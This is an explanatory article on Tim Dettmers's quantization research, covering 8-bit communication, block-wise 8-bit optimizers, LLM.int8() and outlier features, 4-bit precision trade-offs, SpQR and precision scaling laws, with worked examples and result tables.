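# Tim Dettmers's work on low-precision deep learning

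## Storing numbers in fewer bits, and the 2016 gradient experiments

Tim Dettmers is a machine learning researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University. Most of his published work concerns quantization, which means storing the numbers inside a neural network in fewer bits so that a large model takes up less memory and less data has to travel between processors. He also created bitsandbytes, the open-source library in which he released his methods, and Interconnects' *Interviewing Tim Dettmers on open-source AI* introduces him as the lead developer behind most open tools of this kind. In *Research Interests*, Dettmers says his main goal is "to empower everyone to make AI their own". After moving on to coding agents, he still wanted to make the best AI "available and accessible to anyone", as he wrote in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026).

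Dettmers's low-precision work began with the problem that graphics cards training one network together may spend much of their time sending numbers to each other. Dettmers (2015), in *8-Bit Approximations for Parallelism in Deep Learning*, proposed sending those numbers in 8 bits instead of 32. He wrote the paper at the university in Lugano where he took his master's degree, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2016.

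### What a network stores and moves

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers, called weights, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. During training, a program compares the network's final output with the right answer and computes a gradient for each weight, a number that gives the direction and rate at which the error changes with that weight. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with the next batch of examples. Weights, activations and gradients are stored in large arrays called tensors. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per number, a billion weights take up 4 gigabytes.

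Multiplying these numbers takes far less energy than fetching them. In one generation of chips, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about 1,310 femtojoules, while reading 64 bits from the fast memory next to a graphics processor (GPU) takes 350,000 (Lemieux and Overton, *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, 2026). Data transfer has also fallen behind arithmetic in speed. According to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), peak computing power grew 60,000-fold over twenty years, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips only 30-fold. Faster arithmetic does not help a processor that is waiting for data, but using fewer bits per number reduces both the memory needed and the amount of data moved.

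### Quantization in three steps

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2021) describe the general procedure in *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization*. It divides every number in a group by a scaling constant, usually the largest absolute value in the group, so that all of them fall between -1 and 1. For each scaled number, it then finds the nearest value that the smaller data type can represent and stores that value's index. Reversing the process means looking up the value at that index and multiplying it by the scaling constant.

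For example, the numbers 0.12, -0.48, 0.31 and 0.70 can be stored in a 4-bit type whose levels run from -7 to 7, where level k represents k/7. The scaling constant is 0.70.

| Number | Divided by 0.70 | Nearest level | Stored index | Rebuilt number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.171 | 1/7 | 1 | 0.10 |
| -0.48 | -0.686 | -5/7 | -5 | -0.50 |
| 0.31 | 0.443 | 3/7 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 1.000 | 7/7 | 7 | 0.70 |

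The largest number comes back exactly and the others are off by at most 0.02. The four numbers now take 16 bits instead of 128, plus the scaling constant, which adds fewer bits per number as the group grows. Dettmers later countered a drawback of large groups with block-wise quantization, which gives each small block its own constant. Four bits can distinguish sixteen levels, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, leave out -8 because including it makes the range lopsided, which pushed gradients steadily in the negative direction and harmed 8-bit training.

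These levels are evenly spaced. Floating point, the usual computer format for fractions, spaces its values unevenly. One bit gives the sign, some bits give an exponent that sets the rough size, and the rest give the digits. Each increase in the exponent doubles the gap between neighbouring values. The positive half of a common 4-bit version consists of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If 0.70 is scaled to 6, the example is read back as 0.117, -0.467, 0.35 and 0.70. The smallest number is now more accurate, but 0.31 is less accurate.

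The better spacing depends on the data. Chen and colleagues compare the two using the ratio of the largest value in a group to the typical one (the root mean square). In their analysis, evenly spaced levels do better than floating point when this ratio is below 7.55 at 8 bits, or below about 2 at 4 bits. The ratio in the example is 1.5, and the even levels do have the smaller total squared error. For blocks of 32 values from a language model with 8 billion parameters, the upper quartile of this ratio was 2.96, which favours even levels at 8 bits and often floating point at 4.

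### Why four GPUs can be slower than one

There are two ways to divide training among GPUs. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the examples, and the GPUs exchange and average their gradients after each pass. In model parallelism, every GPU holds part of the weights, all of them work on the same examples, and they exchange activations at every layer.

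A year before the paper, Dettmers (2014) calculated in a blog post how much time data parallelism spends on communication. The gradient for a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights takes up 4 million bytes, and a 40-gigabit network card takes about 0.75 milliseconds to send it. With six GPUs in two machines, each machine has to send nine such gradients through the same card, which takes nearly 7 milliseconds. The forward multiplication for that layer takes only 0.2 milliseconds, and the backward one about twice as long.

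Dettmers illustrates this with AlexNet, an image-recognition network of about 60 million parameters. One GPU completes a full training pass in under 100 milliseconds. At 32 bits the gradients take up 0.223 gigabytes, and one transfer at 7 gigabytes per second takes 32 milliseconds. Because pairs of cards share a switch, a full exchange among four GPUs takes as long as four transfers, or 128 milliseconds. This is longer than the computation, so Dettmers concludes that four GPUs would run slower than one. That holds if the four split a single batch and compute nothing while they wait. If each took a full batch, they would still process data faster than one GPU, though training on larger combined batches converges more slowly.

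Model parallelism can send far less data than data parallelism. In a second post, Dettmers (2014) gave the example of a layer with 1,000 by 500 weights and a batch of 128 examples. Data parallelism has to transfer 500,000 gradient values, while model parallelism between two GPUs transfers only 128,000 or 160,000 activations, depending on how the weight matrix is split. For convolutional layers, data parallelism sends less, because these layers slide a small set of weights across an image and so have few weights and many activations. Alex Krizhevsky's *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (2014) therefore used data parallelism for the convolutional layers and model parallelism for the fully connected layers that follow them. Dettmers adopted this scheme, which sends examples through the fully connected layers in sub-batches so that the GPUs can transfer one sub-batch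 while computing on another.

The two methods tolerate error differently, which decided the number of bits. Rounding gradients does little harm as long as the updates are correct in the long run, but errors from rounding activations go straight into the next layer, where they can grow. Dettmers judged fewer than 8 bits too coarse for activations, and 8 bits make a whole byte, which is easy to handle.

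### The dynamic tree data type

With only 256 values to hand out, much depends on where they lie. Ordinary floating point fixes the number of exponent bits in advance. Dettmers let it vary from one number to the next, so that large values get more digits and small ones more range. Reading from the left, the eight bits work as follows:

- One bit holds the sign.
- A run of zeros gives the exponent: *n* zeros multiply the value by 10⁻ⁿ.
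- The first 1 is a flag that ends the run.
- All remaining bits locate the number between 0.1 and 1 by repeated halving.

The number 0.0047 is 0.47 × 10⁻². The sign bit, two zeros for the power of ten and the flag bit leave four bits to store 0.47. These bits locate it by repeatedly halving the interval from 0.1 to 1. It falls in the lower half (0), then in the upper half of what remains (1), the upper half again (1) and the lower half (0). The resulting bits, 0110, place the original number between 0.0044 and 0.0049. A number above 0.1 needs no zeros, so it has six bits for halving, which give 64 positions. Numbers between 0.01 and 0.1 have 32 positions, and those between 0.001 and 0.01 have 16. Dettmers accepted the loss of accuracy below a thousandth because small gradients and activations have less effect on learning.

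He compared the dynamic tree type with evenly spaced levels and with two types that have a fixed exponent. On 25 million random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the dynamic tree had an average relative error of 2.46%, against 6.47% for even levels and between 6 and 7% for the other two. Even levels had a slightly lower absolute error, at 0.0004 against 0.0005. On gradients from a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the relative error was 3 to 5% for the dynamic tree, depending on the layer, and 5 to 6% for even levels.

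The better approximation made no visible difference to training. On MNIST, none of the four 8-bit types differed significantly from 32-bit training (p = 0.59 for data parallelism and 0.71 for model parallelism). On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the test errors of all the 8-bit types and of 32-bit training were within 2% of each other in relative terms. On ImageNet, a large image collection, Dettmers tested only the dynamic tree, using it to train AlexNet. The right label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 18.65% of test images, compared with 18.55% at 32 bits. The experiments therefore give much stronger support for 8-bit communication than for the dynamic tree.

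For MNIST, Dettmers had a single GPU and simulated a cluster on it by using only 8-bit values. This tests accuracy more strictly than a real cluster would, since each GPU in a real cluster would keep its own gradients at 32 bits, but it gives no information about speed.

### Measured and predicted speed

Between two real GPUs, 8-bit messages took half as long as 32-bit ones. The data shrank fourfold, but the measured time includes compression and decompression, about 1 and 0.5 nanoseconds per number. The larger speedups in the paper are predictions. Dettmers timed AlexNet's layers and the transfers between cards, and counted only the transfer time that the GPUs could not hide behind computation. For four GPUs the sum is

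speedup = (4 × 104.1) / (97.6 + 0.05 + 13.36 + *t*)

Here 104.1 milliseconds is the time for a full pass on one GPU, 97.6 is the part spent outside the fully connected layers, 0.05 is the one gradient exchange that doesn't overlap with computation, and 13.36 is the time the four sub-batches spend in the fully connected layers. Using 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the exposed transfer time *t* from 6.81 milliseconds to 2.55, which raises the speedup from 3.53 to 3.67. The gain is small because the GPUs exchange the convolutional layers' gradients while they compute, even at 32 bits. Almost all the benefit comes from compressing activations.

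For 96 GPUs in 32 machines, Dettmers combined such timings with published benchmarks of network hardware.

| Sub-batch size | Speedup, 32-bit | Speedup, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13.4x | 13.8x |
| 256 | 20x | 24.4x |
| 512 | 23x | 39.3x |
| 1,024 | 14.8x | 48.6x |
| 2,048 | 11.3x | 50.6x |
| 12,288 | 1.3x | 9.7x |

The abstract compares a speedup of "50x and more" with one of 23x. These are the best results in each column, but they come from different sub-batch sizes. At a sub-batch size of 512, the comparison is 39.3x with 23x. Larger sub-batches also slow convergence, which the speedups don't account for.

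There is little evidence that the model is accurate. It predicted a 3.71x speedup for Krizhevsky's system, where Krizhevsky had measured 3.66x, but that system had four GPUs and sent 32-bit numbers, so this comparison doesn't test the model's predictions for the cluster or for compression. The appendix also mistakenly lists 8-bit messages at an eighth of the 32-bit size (18 kilobytes against 144, for example), when they should be a quarter. Using the paper's own timings for messages of the correct size lowers the best predicted 8-bit speedup to about 38x, which is still well above 23x.

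### One bit per gradient

Others had already gone much lower than 8 bits. In *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training* (2014), Seide, Fu and colleagues sent a single bit per gradient value when training speech-recognition networks. Their method relies on error feedback, in which each GPU stores its rounding error and adds it to the next gradient. Suppose a gradient is 0.3 at every step and the bit can only mean +0.5 or -0.5. The GPU sends +0.5 and carries over -0.2. The next value is then 0.1, so it sends +0.5 again and carries over -0.4. After five steps it has sent +0.5 four times and -0.5 once, for a total of 1.5, which equals five times 0.3.

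Seide and colleagues timed their system on real hardware. On a server with eight GPUs, it ran 3.6 times as fast as one GPU with batches of 2,880 samples, and 6.3 times as fast with batches of about 16,000. A larger model on 20 servers with two GPUs each ran ten times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy. So one bit could replace eight for gradients, and the evidence of a speedup was better than Dettmers's. His case for 8 bits rests on the activations, where error feedback cannot help because each forward pass has to be accurate on its own. He also pointed out that pure data parallelism needs larger batches as GPUs are added, a requirement his sub-batches avoid.

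Both lines of work have continued in language models. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) combined error feedback with 2-bit values and sent only the largest entries, about 3% of the total. For a model with 512 million parameters, each message shrank from 1.02 gigabytes to 17 megabytes, and the final loss was 2.70, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. *GeoFP8* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 8-bit gradients to cut gradient traffic by 75% on 64 GPUs, but total training time fell by only 7.6% because computation and other overheads remained. Plain 8-bit rounding saved 10.79% of the time but hurt the model's performance on later tasks more.

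The closest modern counterpart to the compressed activations of 2016 is in DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the model's GPUs send activations to one another in 8-bit floating point, which takes half the traffic of 16 bits. They send the results back in 16 bits to preserve accuracy. DeepSeek's engineers also tried a logarithmic 8-bit type that adapts its range to each block of values, and found it more precise than standard 8-bit floating point.

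## Outliers, the main obstacle to 8-bit precision

A shared scaling constant works well when all the numbers in a group are similar in size. Adding a fifth number, 7.0, to the four in the earlier example raises the constant from 0.70 to 7.0, which widens the gap between neighbouring 4-bit levels from 0.1 to 1.

| Number | Divided by 7.0 | Nearest level | Rebuilt number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.017 | 0 | 0 |
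| -0.48 | -0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.100 | 1/7 | 1.0 |
| 7.0 | 1.000 | 7/7 | 7.0 |

Three of the original numbers become zero, and the fourth is far off. With these levels, any number smaller than 1/14 of the largest rounds to zero. Evenly spaced 8-bit levels, from -127 to 127, lower that limit to 1/254, but even this is too coarse for some tensors in large networks.

Dettmers found such outliers in optimizer states and in the activations of large language models. In optimizer states, he could limit their effect by dividing the tensor into small blocks. In the activations, they appeared in almost every row of the matrix, so he had to exclude them from the 8-bit calculation.

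### Block-wise quantization and 8-bit optimizers

Adam, a standard training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter. If *g* is the latest gradient, it updates them as follows:

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*r* ← β₂*r* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

The optimizer then subtracts α*m*/√(*r* + ε) from the weight, where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first state, *m*, smooths the gradient over time. The second, *r*, tracks its usual size, so that weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. At 32 bits each, the two states take up 8 bytes per parameter, or 8 gigabytes for a billion parameters. In *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization*, Dettmers and colleagues reduced this to 2 bytes per parameter.

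Rounding the second state is risky because Adam divides by its square root. If a weight's gradients are 16 times smaller than the largest in the tensor, its second state is 256 times smaller, and evenly spaced 8-bit levels round it to zero. The denominator is then only √ε, so the weight takes a huge step. In *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States*, Gupta, Celente and colleagues (2025) later proved that the error of Adam with evenly spaced levels can grow without bound, and traced this to the denominator.

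Block-wise quantization splits each optimizer state into blocks of 2,048 values, each with its own scaling constant. An outlier then reduces precision only within its own block, and dequantization recovers the largest value in each block exactly. Storing a 32-bit constant per block adds about 0.016 bits per value. Block-wise quantization is also faster, because each GPU core can find the maximum of its own block without waiting for the others.

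Within the blocks, the method uses a variant of the dynamic tree data type from 2016. The second state is never negative, so the variant uses the sign bit for extra precision. For each update, the GPU converts the states to 32 bits in its registers, computes the new values and stores them in 8 bits.

The last component is a stable embedding layer. An embedding layer turns each word into a list of numbers, and because some words are far more common than others, its gradients vary widely. Dettmers and colleagues drew the layer's starting values from a uniform distribution, which has fewer extremes than a normal one, and normalized its output. They also kept this one layer's optimizer states at 32 bits.

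They tested combinations of the components on a language model with 209 million parameters, using several hyperparameter settings for each. The table shows the share of runs that crashed or diverged and the median perplexity of the rest. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Failed runs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Adam | 0% | 16.7 |
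| 32-bit Adam, stable embedding | 0% | 16.3 |
| 8-bit Adam, even levels | 90% | 253.0 |
| 8-bit Adam, even levels, stable embedding | 50% | 194.4 |
| 8-bit Adam, dynamic type | 10% | 18.6 |
| 8-bit Adam, dynamic type, stable embedding | 0% | 17.7 |
| 8-bit Adam, dynamic type, blocks | 0% | 16.8 |
| 8-bit Adam, all three | 0% | 16.4 |

The full method appears to beat 32-bit Adam because only the full method includes the embedding layer. That layer helps both, so the fair comparison is between 16.4 for the full method and 16.3 for 32-bit Adam with the layer. At this size, the data type makes the largest difference, unlike in the 2016 experiments.

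Blocks matter more in larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, four out of five runs failed with the dynamic type and the stable embedding but no blocks. At 1.5 billion, the full method reached the same perplexity as 32-bit Adam (9.0), saved 8.5 gigabytes of memory and took 297 GPU-days instead of 308. That comparison used only one run of each optimizer, because each run took almost a GPU-year. On smaller tasks, including translation and image classification, 8-bit optimizers also matched 32-bit ones with unchanged hyperparameters. But the memory saving depends on the number of parameters, and for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it was only 0.1 gigabytes.

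Gupta and colleagues, however, found that 8-bit Adam with the dynamic type lagged behind the 32-bit version in runs with a 405-million-parameter model, and that it diverged with evenly spaced levels. They also used blocks of 2,048 with Muon, a newer optimizer that keeps a single state for the hidden layers' weight matrices and lacks Adam's denominator. Evenly spaced levels were enough for Muon, and at 2.7 billion parameters the validation loss was 2.346, against 2.345 at 32 bits. *MuonQ* (2026) reduces Muon's states to 4 bits.

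### Splitting the matrix multiplication

In *LLM.int8()* (2022), Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues turned from training to inference, the use of a finished model. They wanted both the weights and activations of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in 8 bits so that the GPU could multiply whole numbers directly.

In a transformer, the activations entering a layer form a matrix *X* with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) and one column for each feature. The layer multiplies *X* by a weight matrix *W*, so each output is the sum of the products of one row of *X* and one column of *W*. Vector-wise quantization gives every such row and column its own scaling constant:

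*Y*ᵢⱼ ≈ (*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ / 127²) × Σₖ *X̂*ᵢₖ*Ŵ*ₖⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is the largest absolute value in row *i* of the activations, *b*ⱼ is the largest in column *j* of the weights, and the hats mark 8-bit whole numbers. The constants are the same for every term of the sum, so the GPU can apply them once at the end.

This does not help when outliers fill whole columns of *X*, because nearly every row then contains one. In a model with 13 billion parameters, ordinary features usually lie between -3.5 and 3.5, while the most common outlier feature has a median of -58. If the largest value in a row is 60, the levels are 0.47 apart and only 15 of them fall in the ordinary range. The 8-bit type is then no finer for ordinary features than the 4-bit type in the example above.

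LLM.int8() therefore splits the multiplication. It uses 16 bits for every column of *X* that contains a value above 6.0 in size, along with the matching rows of *W*. It multiplies everything else in 8 bits and adds the two results. For example, if a row contains 0.2, -0.1 and 60, quantizing them together turns the two small values into zero. Moving 60 to the 16-bit part lowers the scaling constant to 0.2, and the small values are recovered with errors below 0.001. Models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven outlier columns, so more than 99.9% of the values stayed in 8 bits. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the method reduced memory use by a factor of 1.96 compared with 16 bits.

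The next table shows perplexity on web text. The "zeropoint" method shifts the range so that lopsided data use all the quantization levels, which helps because most outlier features are always positive or always negative.

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one constant per tensor | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
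| 8-bit, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| 8-bit, vector-wise, zeropoint | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Only LLM.int8() matches 32-bit performance at every model size. With ordinary vector-wise quantization, the 13-billion-parameter model performs worse than the model half its size. On Meta's OPT models, which have up to 175 billion parameters, LLM.int8() maintains 16-bit accuracy at every size, while accuracy with the vector-wise method falls to the level of random guessing.

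The method saves memory more reliably than time. A single large multiplication ran at 0.14 times the 16-bit speed in the smallest GPT-3 configuration, 0.86 times at 6.7 billion parameters and 1.81 times at 175 billion. Generating text with BLOOM on eight GPUs took 253 milliseconds per token in 8 bits, compared with 239 in 16 bits. But the 8-bit model also fitted on three of these GPUs, where it took 247 milliseconds.

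The split makes the computation irregular, which suits GPUs poorly, as *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) and *CodeQuant2* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) both point out. Later methods therefore avoid the split. They use the identity *XW* = (*XT*)(*T*⁻¹*W*), which holds for any invertible matrix *T*. SmoothQuant uses a *T* that shrinks the outlier columns and enlarges the matching weights. QuaRot uses a rotation, which spreads each outlier over many features. For example, a rotation can turn (60, 0, 0, 0) into (30, 30, 30, 30), which halves the largest value without changing the row's length. The whole multiplication can then run in low precision.

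Training in 8 bits needed a different split between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) introduced SwitchBack, which keeps the weight-gradient multiplication in 16 bits because that multiplication sums over every token in the batch and so accumulates the most rounding noise. In short training runs of a 1-billion-parameter vision-language model, SwitchBack came within 0.1 percentage points of 16-bit accuracy and ran 13 to 25% faster, while the LLM.int8() routines lost 5.9 points.

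### Outlier features and model size

*LLM.int8()* also made a claim about how outliers arise as models grow. Dettmers and colleagues counted a feature as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. They chose 6.0 because keeping every feature of at least that magnitude in 16 bits stopped perplexity from getting worse. They set the other two thresholds so that the smallest model had a single outlier feature.

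As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected by outliers jumped from about 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions affected jumped from about 35% to 75%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six features. Dettmers and colleagues called this change a phase shift and linked it to the failure of ordinary 8-bit methods.

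Dettmers and his colleagues also tested whether the models depend on these features. Setting them to zero, at most seven in any model, raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%. In attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from others, the average weight on the top token fell from about 40% to about 20%. Setting seven random features to zero raised perplexity by only 0.1%.

The evidence for a threshold at 6.7 billion parameters is weaker than the evidence that the features matter. The 6-billion-parameter model came from the research group EleutherAI and the 6.7-billion one from Meta, so the jump is between two models that different teams trained in different ways. Within Meta's own series, outliers affected 64% of the layers at 1.3 billion parameters, 52% at 2.7 billion and 100% at 6.7 billion. The perplexity table shows no sudden worsening at 6.7 billion either. Vector-wise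 quantization raises perplexity by about 6% there, as it does at 1.3 billion, and by 32% at 13 billion. Dettmers and colleagues noted that the spread of outliers looks smooth when plotted against perplexity, and suggested that size was only one factor among many.

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested this by training 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture in different ways, each for up to 75,000 steps. They varied weight decay (a penalty on large weights), gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update's gradient), dropout (randomly switching off part of the network) and the 16-bit format. They then applied vector-wise 8-bit quantization, with no 16-bit part, and measured the change in accuracy on eight tasks.

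Without clipping, a weight decay of 0.1 led to a loss of 0.09%, and a weight decay of 0.001 to a loss of 1.36%. Adding clipping to the weaker decay turned the loss into a gain of 0.41%. More dropout made quantization more harmful. The worst result, a loss of 1.73%, came from combining a weight decay of 0.01 with float16 rather than bfloat16, which has a wider range.

Ahmadian and colleagues then used the most favourable settings to train models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's average accuracy was 77.31 before quantization and 77.39 after. (The paper's introduction gives a loss of about 0.25%, which is also negligible.) On three of the tasks, the model lost 0.01%, compared with about 42% for OPT-66B. None of the 6-billion-parameter variants or fully trained models had any outlier features by the 2022 definition.

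Size alone does not produce outlier features, since a 52-billion-parameter model had none. The controlled runs do less to explain why OPT failed so badly, because even the worst of them lost under 2%. OPT also differed from these models in more than the four settings, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not vary architecture. The jump at 6.7 billion parameters is best read as describing the models that existed in 2022.

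Later work supports the other part of the 2022 account, that outliers sit in a few fixed features. *OCGQuant* (2026) reports outliers in every model tested, concentrated in a few features that stay the same from token to token. Their severity varies widely between model families and is greatest in Alibaba's Qwen3. Liu and colleagues still describe outliers as a major obstacle in models that reason at length before answering. Over the first 30 tokens of such reasoning, activations vary about 20% more than when the model answers directly, and early rounding errors can carry through the rest of the answer.

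### What outliers do

Recent work also explains why removing the outliers did so much damage. Transformers contain normalization layers, which divide each token's features by their root mean square. If a token has 4,096 features of size 1 and one of them grows to 640, the root mean square rises to about 10, and normalization shrinks the other features tenfold. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that models use outliers to rescale the other features in this way. In support, they found that the weights applied to the outlier features after normalization are very small, such as 0.006 where the average is 1.

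Their experiments with 2-billion-parameter models support this. The standard model's largest activation was about 6,000. Capping activations at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. Replacing normalization with a function that treats each feature separately lowered the peak to 73 but raised the loss to 2.216. When they instead added small learned gates that could rescale features directly, the peak fell to 430 and the loss improved to 1.951. So the network needs some way to rescale its features, but it can do this without outliers.

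A related kind of outlier affects only a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these "massive activations" to one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones. The values then pass almost unchanged through the middle layers until a late block cancels them. Changes to the architecture can suppress them without harming language modelling.

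The optimizer also affects outliers. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, linked outliers to normalization layers and to the large separate learning rates that Adam gives individual weights. After they changed both in a 125-million-parameter model, 8-bit quantization raised its perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87, compared with a rise from 16.00 to 63.4 in the standard version. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Outlier-Safe Pre-Training has since produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, that has no extreme outliers. The method combines the Muon optimizer with two changes to the architecture, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the result does not isolate the optimizer's contribution.

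However, a model with fewer outliers is not always easier to quantize. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models to the same loss with up to six optimizers, then quantized weights and activations to 4 bits. Muon produced the smallest outliers and Shampoo, another optimizer, the largest. Yet at 1.5 billion parameters, the quantized Muon model scored 47.75% on three tasks, compared with 62.51% for Adam and 63.88% for Shampoo. The researchers attribute this to the way errors build up from layer to layer, which the size of the outliers in any one layer does not reflect.

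## How many bits a model needs

A graphics card's fixed memory can hold a large model with few bits per parameter or a smaller model with more. For example, 60 billion parameters at 4 bits take up 30 gigabytes, and so do 30 billion at 8 bits. The two models have the same total model bits, the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, measured which choice is more accurate.

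Total model bits also largely determine speed when a model serves only a few users. The GPU reads every weight for each new token, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. With 3-bit weights, OPT-175B ran up to 4.46 times as fast as with 16-bit weights, close to the 5.33-fold reduction in bits. Total bits affect speed less on a busy server, which handles many requests together and so does more calculation with each weight it reads.

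### Why 4 bits won

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer used models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families. They rounded the weights to between 3 and 8 bits, left the activations at 16 bits, and scored the models on four language tasks. They ran more than 35,000 experiments in total, varying the data type, block size and treatment of outliers.

For the same total number of model bits, accuracy rose as the number of bits per parameter decreased from 16 to 4, then fell at 3. The one exception was the largest BLOOM model, where 3 bits did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. The curves for different bit widths were almost parallel, so the best width hardly depended on model size.

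Going from 8 bits to 4 makes room for twice as many parameters, which improves accuracy more than the coarser rounding reduces it. Going from 4 to 3 makes room for only a third more parameters, while the number of levels drops from 16 to 8. At 3 bits the largest OPT and Pythia models scored close to chance. Models come in only a few sizes, so 4 bits is not always the best choice in practice. A 48-gigabyte card can hold a 66-billion-parameter model at 5 bits but not a 175-billion-parameter one at 4, so 5 bits is the better choice for that card.

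Small blocks and a suitable data type both improved 4-bit models. For Pythia, reducing the block size from 1,024 to 64 added 0.24 bits per parameter and raised accuracy almost as much as going from 4 bits to 5. The best data type was quantile quantization, which places the levels so that each represents an equal share of the weights. Floating point usually came next, ahead of evenly spaced levels and Dettmers's dynamic data type from 2016. At 6 to 8 bits, neither block size nor data type mattered, because the weights already had enough precision.

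Dettmers and Zettlemoyer also kept the 2% of weight dimensions most affected by outliers in 16 bits. This stopped the 3-bit OPT and Pythia models from collapsing, but they still did worse than 4-bit models of the same total size. The change did not improve 4-bit models.

These results apply to methods that round each weight without using any data. GPTQ, another post-training method, runs sample text through the model and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. In one comparison with blocks of 64, GPTQ at 2 bits reached a perplexity of 9.18, better than the 9.99 from plain rounding at 3 bits. A method like GPTQ can therefore lower the best width below 4 bits.

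### Extra bits for sensitive weights

*SpQR* (Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues, 2023) combined GPTQ with a more selective treatment of outliers. For each weight, the method estimates the error that rounding would add to the layer's output after the other weights are adjusted to compensate. In some cases, 1% of the weights caused over 75% of the total error. SpQR keeps these outliers, roughly 1% of the weights, in 16 bits wherever they are in the matrix, and stores the rest in 3 or 4 bits.

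SpQR is only useful if the extra data it stores with the weights stays small. With 3-bit weights in groups of 16, each group needs a 3-bit scaling constant and a 3-bit offset, which together add 0.375 bits per weight. SpQR quantizes these numbers too, and the constants for that second step add 0.25 bits per weight. An outlier takes about 32 bits, half for its value and half for its position, so keeping 1% of weights as outliers adds 0.32 bits per weight. The total is about 3.9 bits per weight.

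The next table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for two of Meta's LLaMA models.

| Method | 7B: bits per weight | 7B: perplexity | 65B: bits per weight | 65B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 16 | 5.68 | 16 | 3.53 |
| SpQR, 4-bit base | 4.63 | 5.73 | 4.71 | 3.57 |
| SpQR, 3-bit base | 3.94 | 5.87 | 3.90 | 3.68 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6.13 | 4 | 3.83 |
| Plain rounding | 4 | 6.43 | 4 | 3.87 |

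At about 4.7 bits per parameter, SpQR loses around 1%. At just under 4 bits it loses 3 to 4%, about half as much as GPTQ. Part of the advantage comes from SpQR's small groups, which the rival methods had no room for at exactly 4 bits. On the 65-billion-parameter model, a 3-bit version with small groups but no separately stored outliers already reached a perplexity of 3.74.

The results also favor a larger quantized model over a smaller unquantized one. LLaMA-13B at 3.96 bits takes up 6.4 gigabytes and has a perplexity of 5.22, while the unquantized 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and has a perplexity of 5.68. SpQR cut memory use by a factor of 3.4 or more, but models generated text only 20 to 30% faster than with 16-bit weights. Dettmers and colleagues measured perplexity and accuracy on short tasks, but not the quality of longer generated text.

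### More training data, more damage

The 2022 study varied the size of the models and the number of bits, but not the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models to fill this gap. Most had between 30 and 220 million parameters, and the training sets ranged from 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. For models trained in 16 bits and quantized afterwards, they found that the loss rises by about

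δ = *C* × (*D*ᵃ / *N*ᵇ) × e^(−*P*/γ)

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *P* the number of bits after quantization. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. Since *a* and *b* are similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor.

A common rule for making the best use of training compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models on far more, because small models take less compute to run. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter. In the experiments, further training eventually made the quantized model worse for the smallest models trained on the most tokens per parameter, because the added rounding error outweighed the gain from the extra training.

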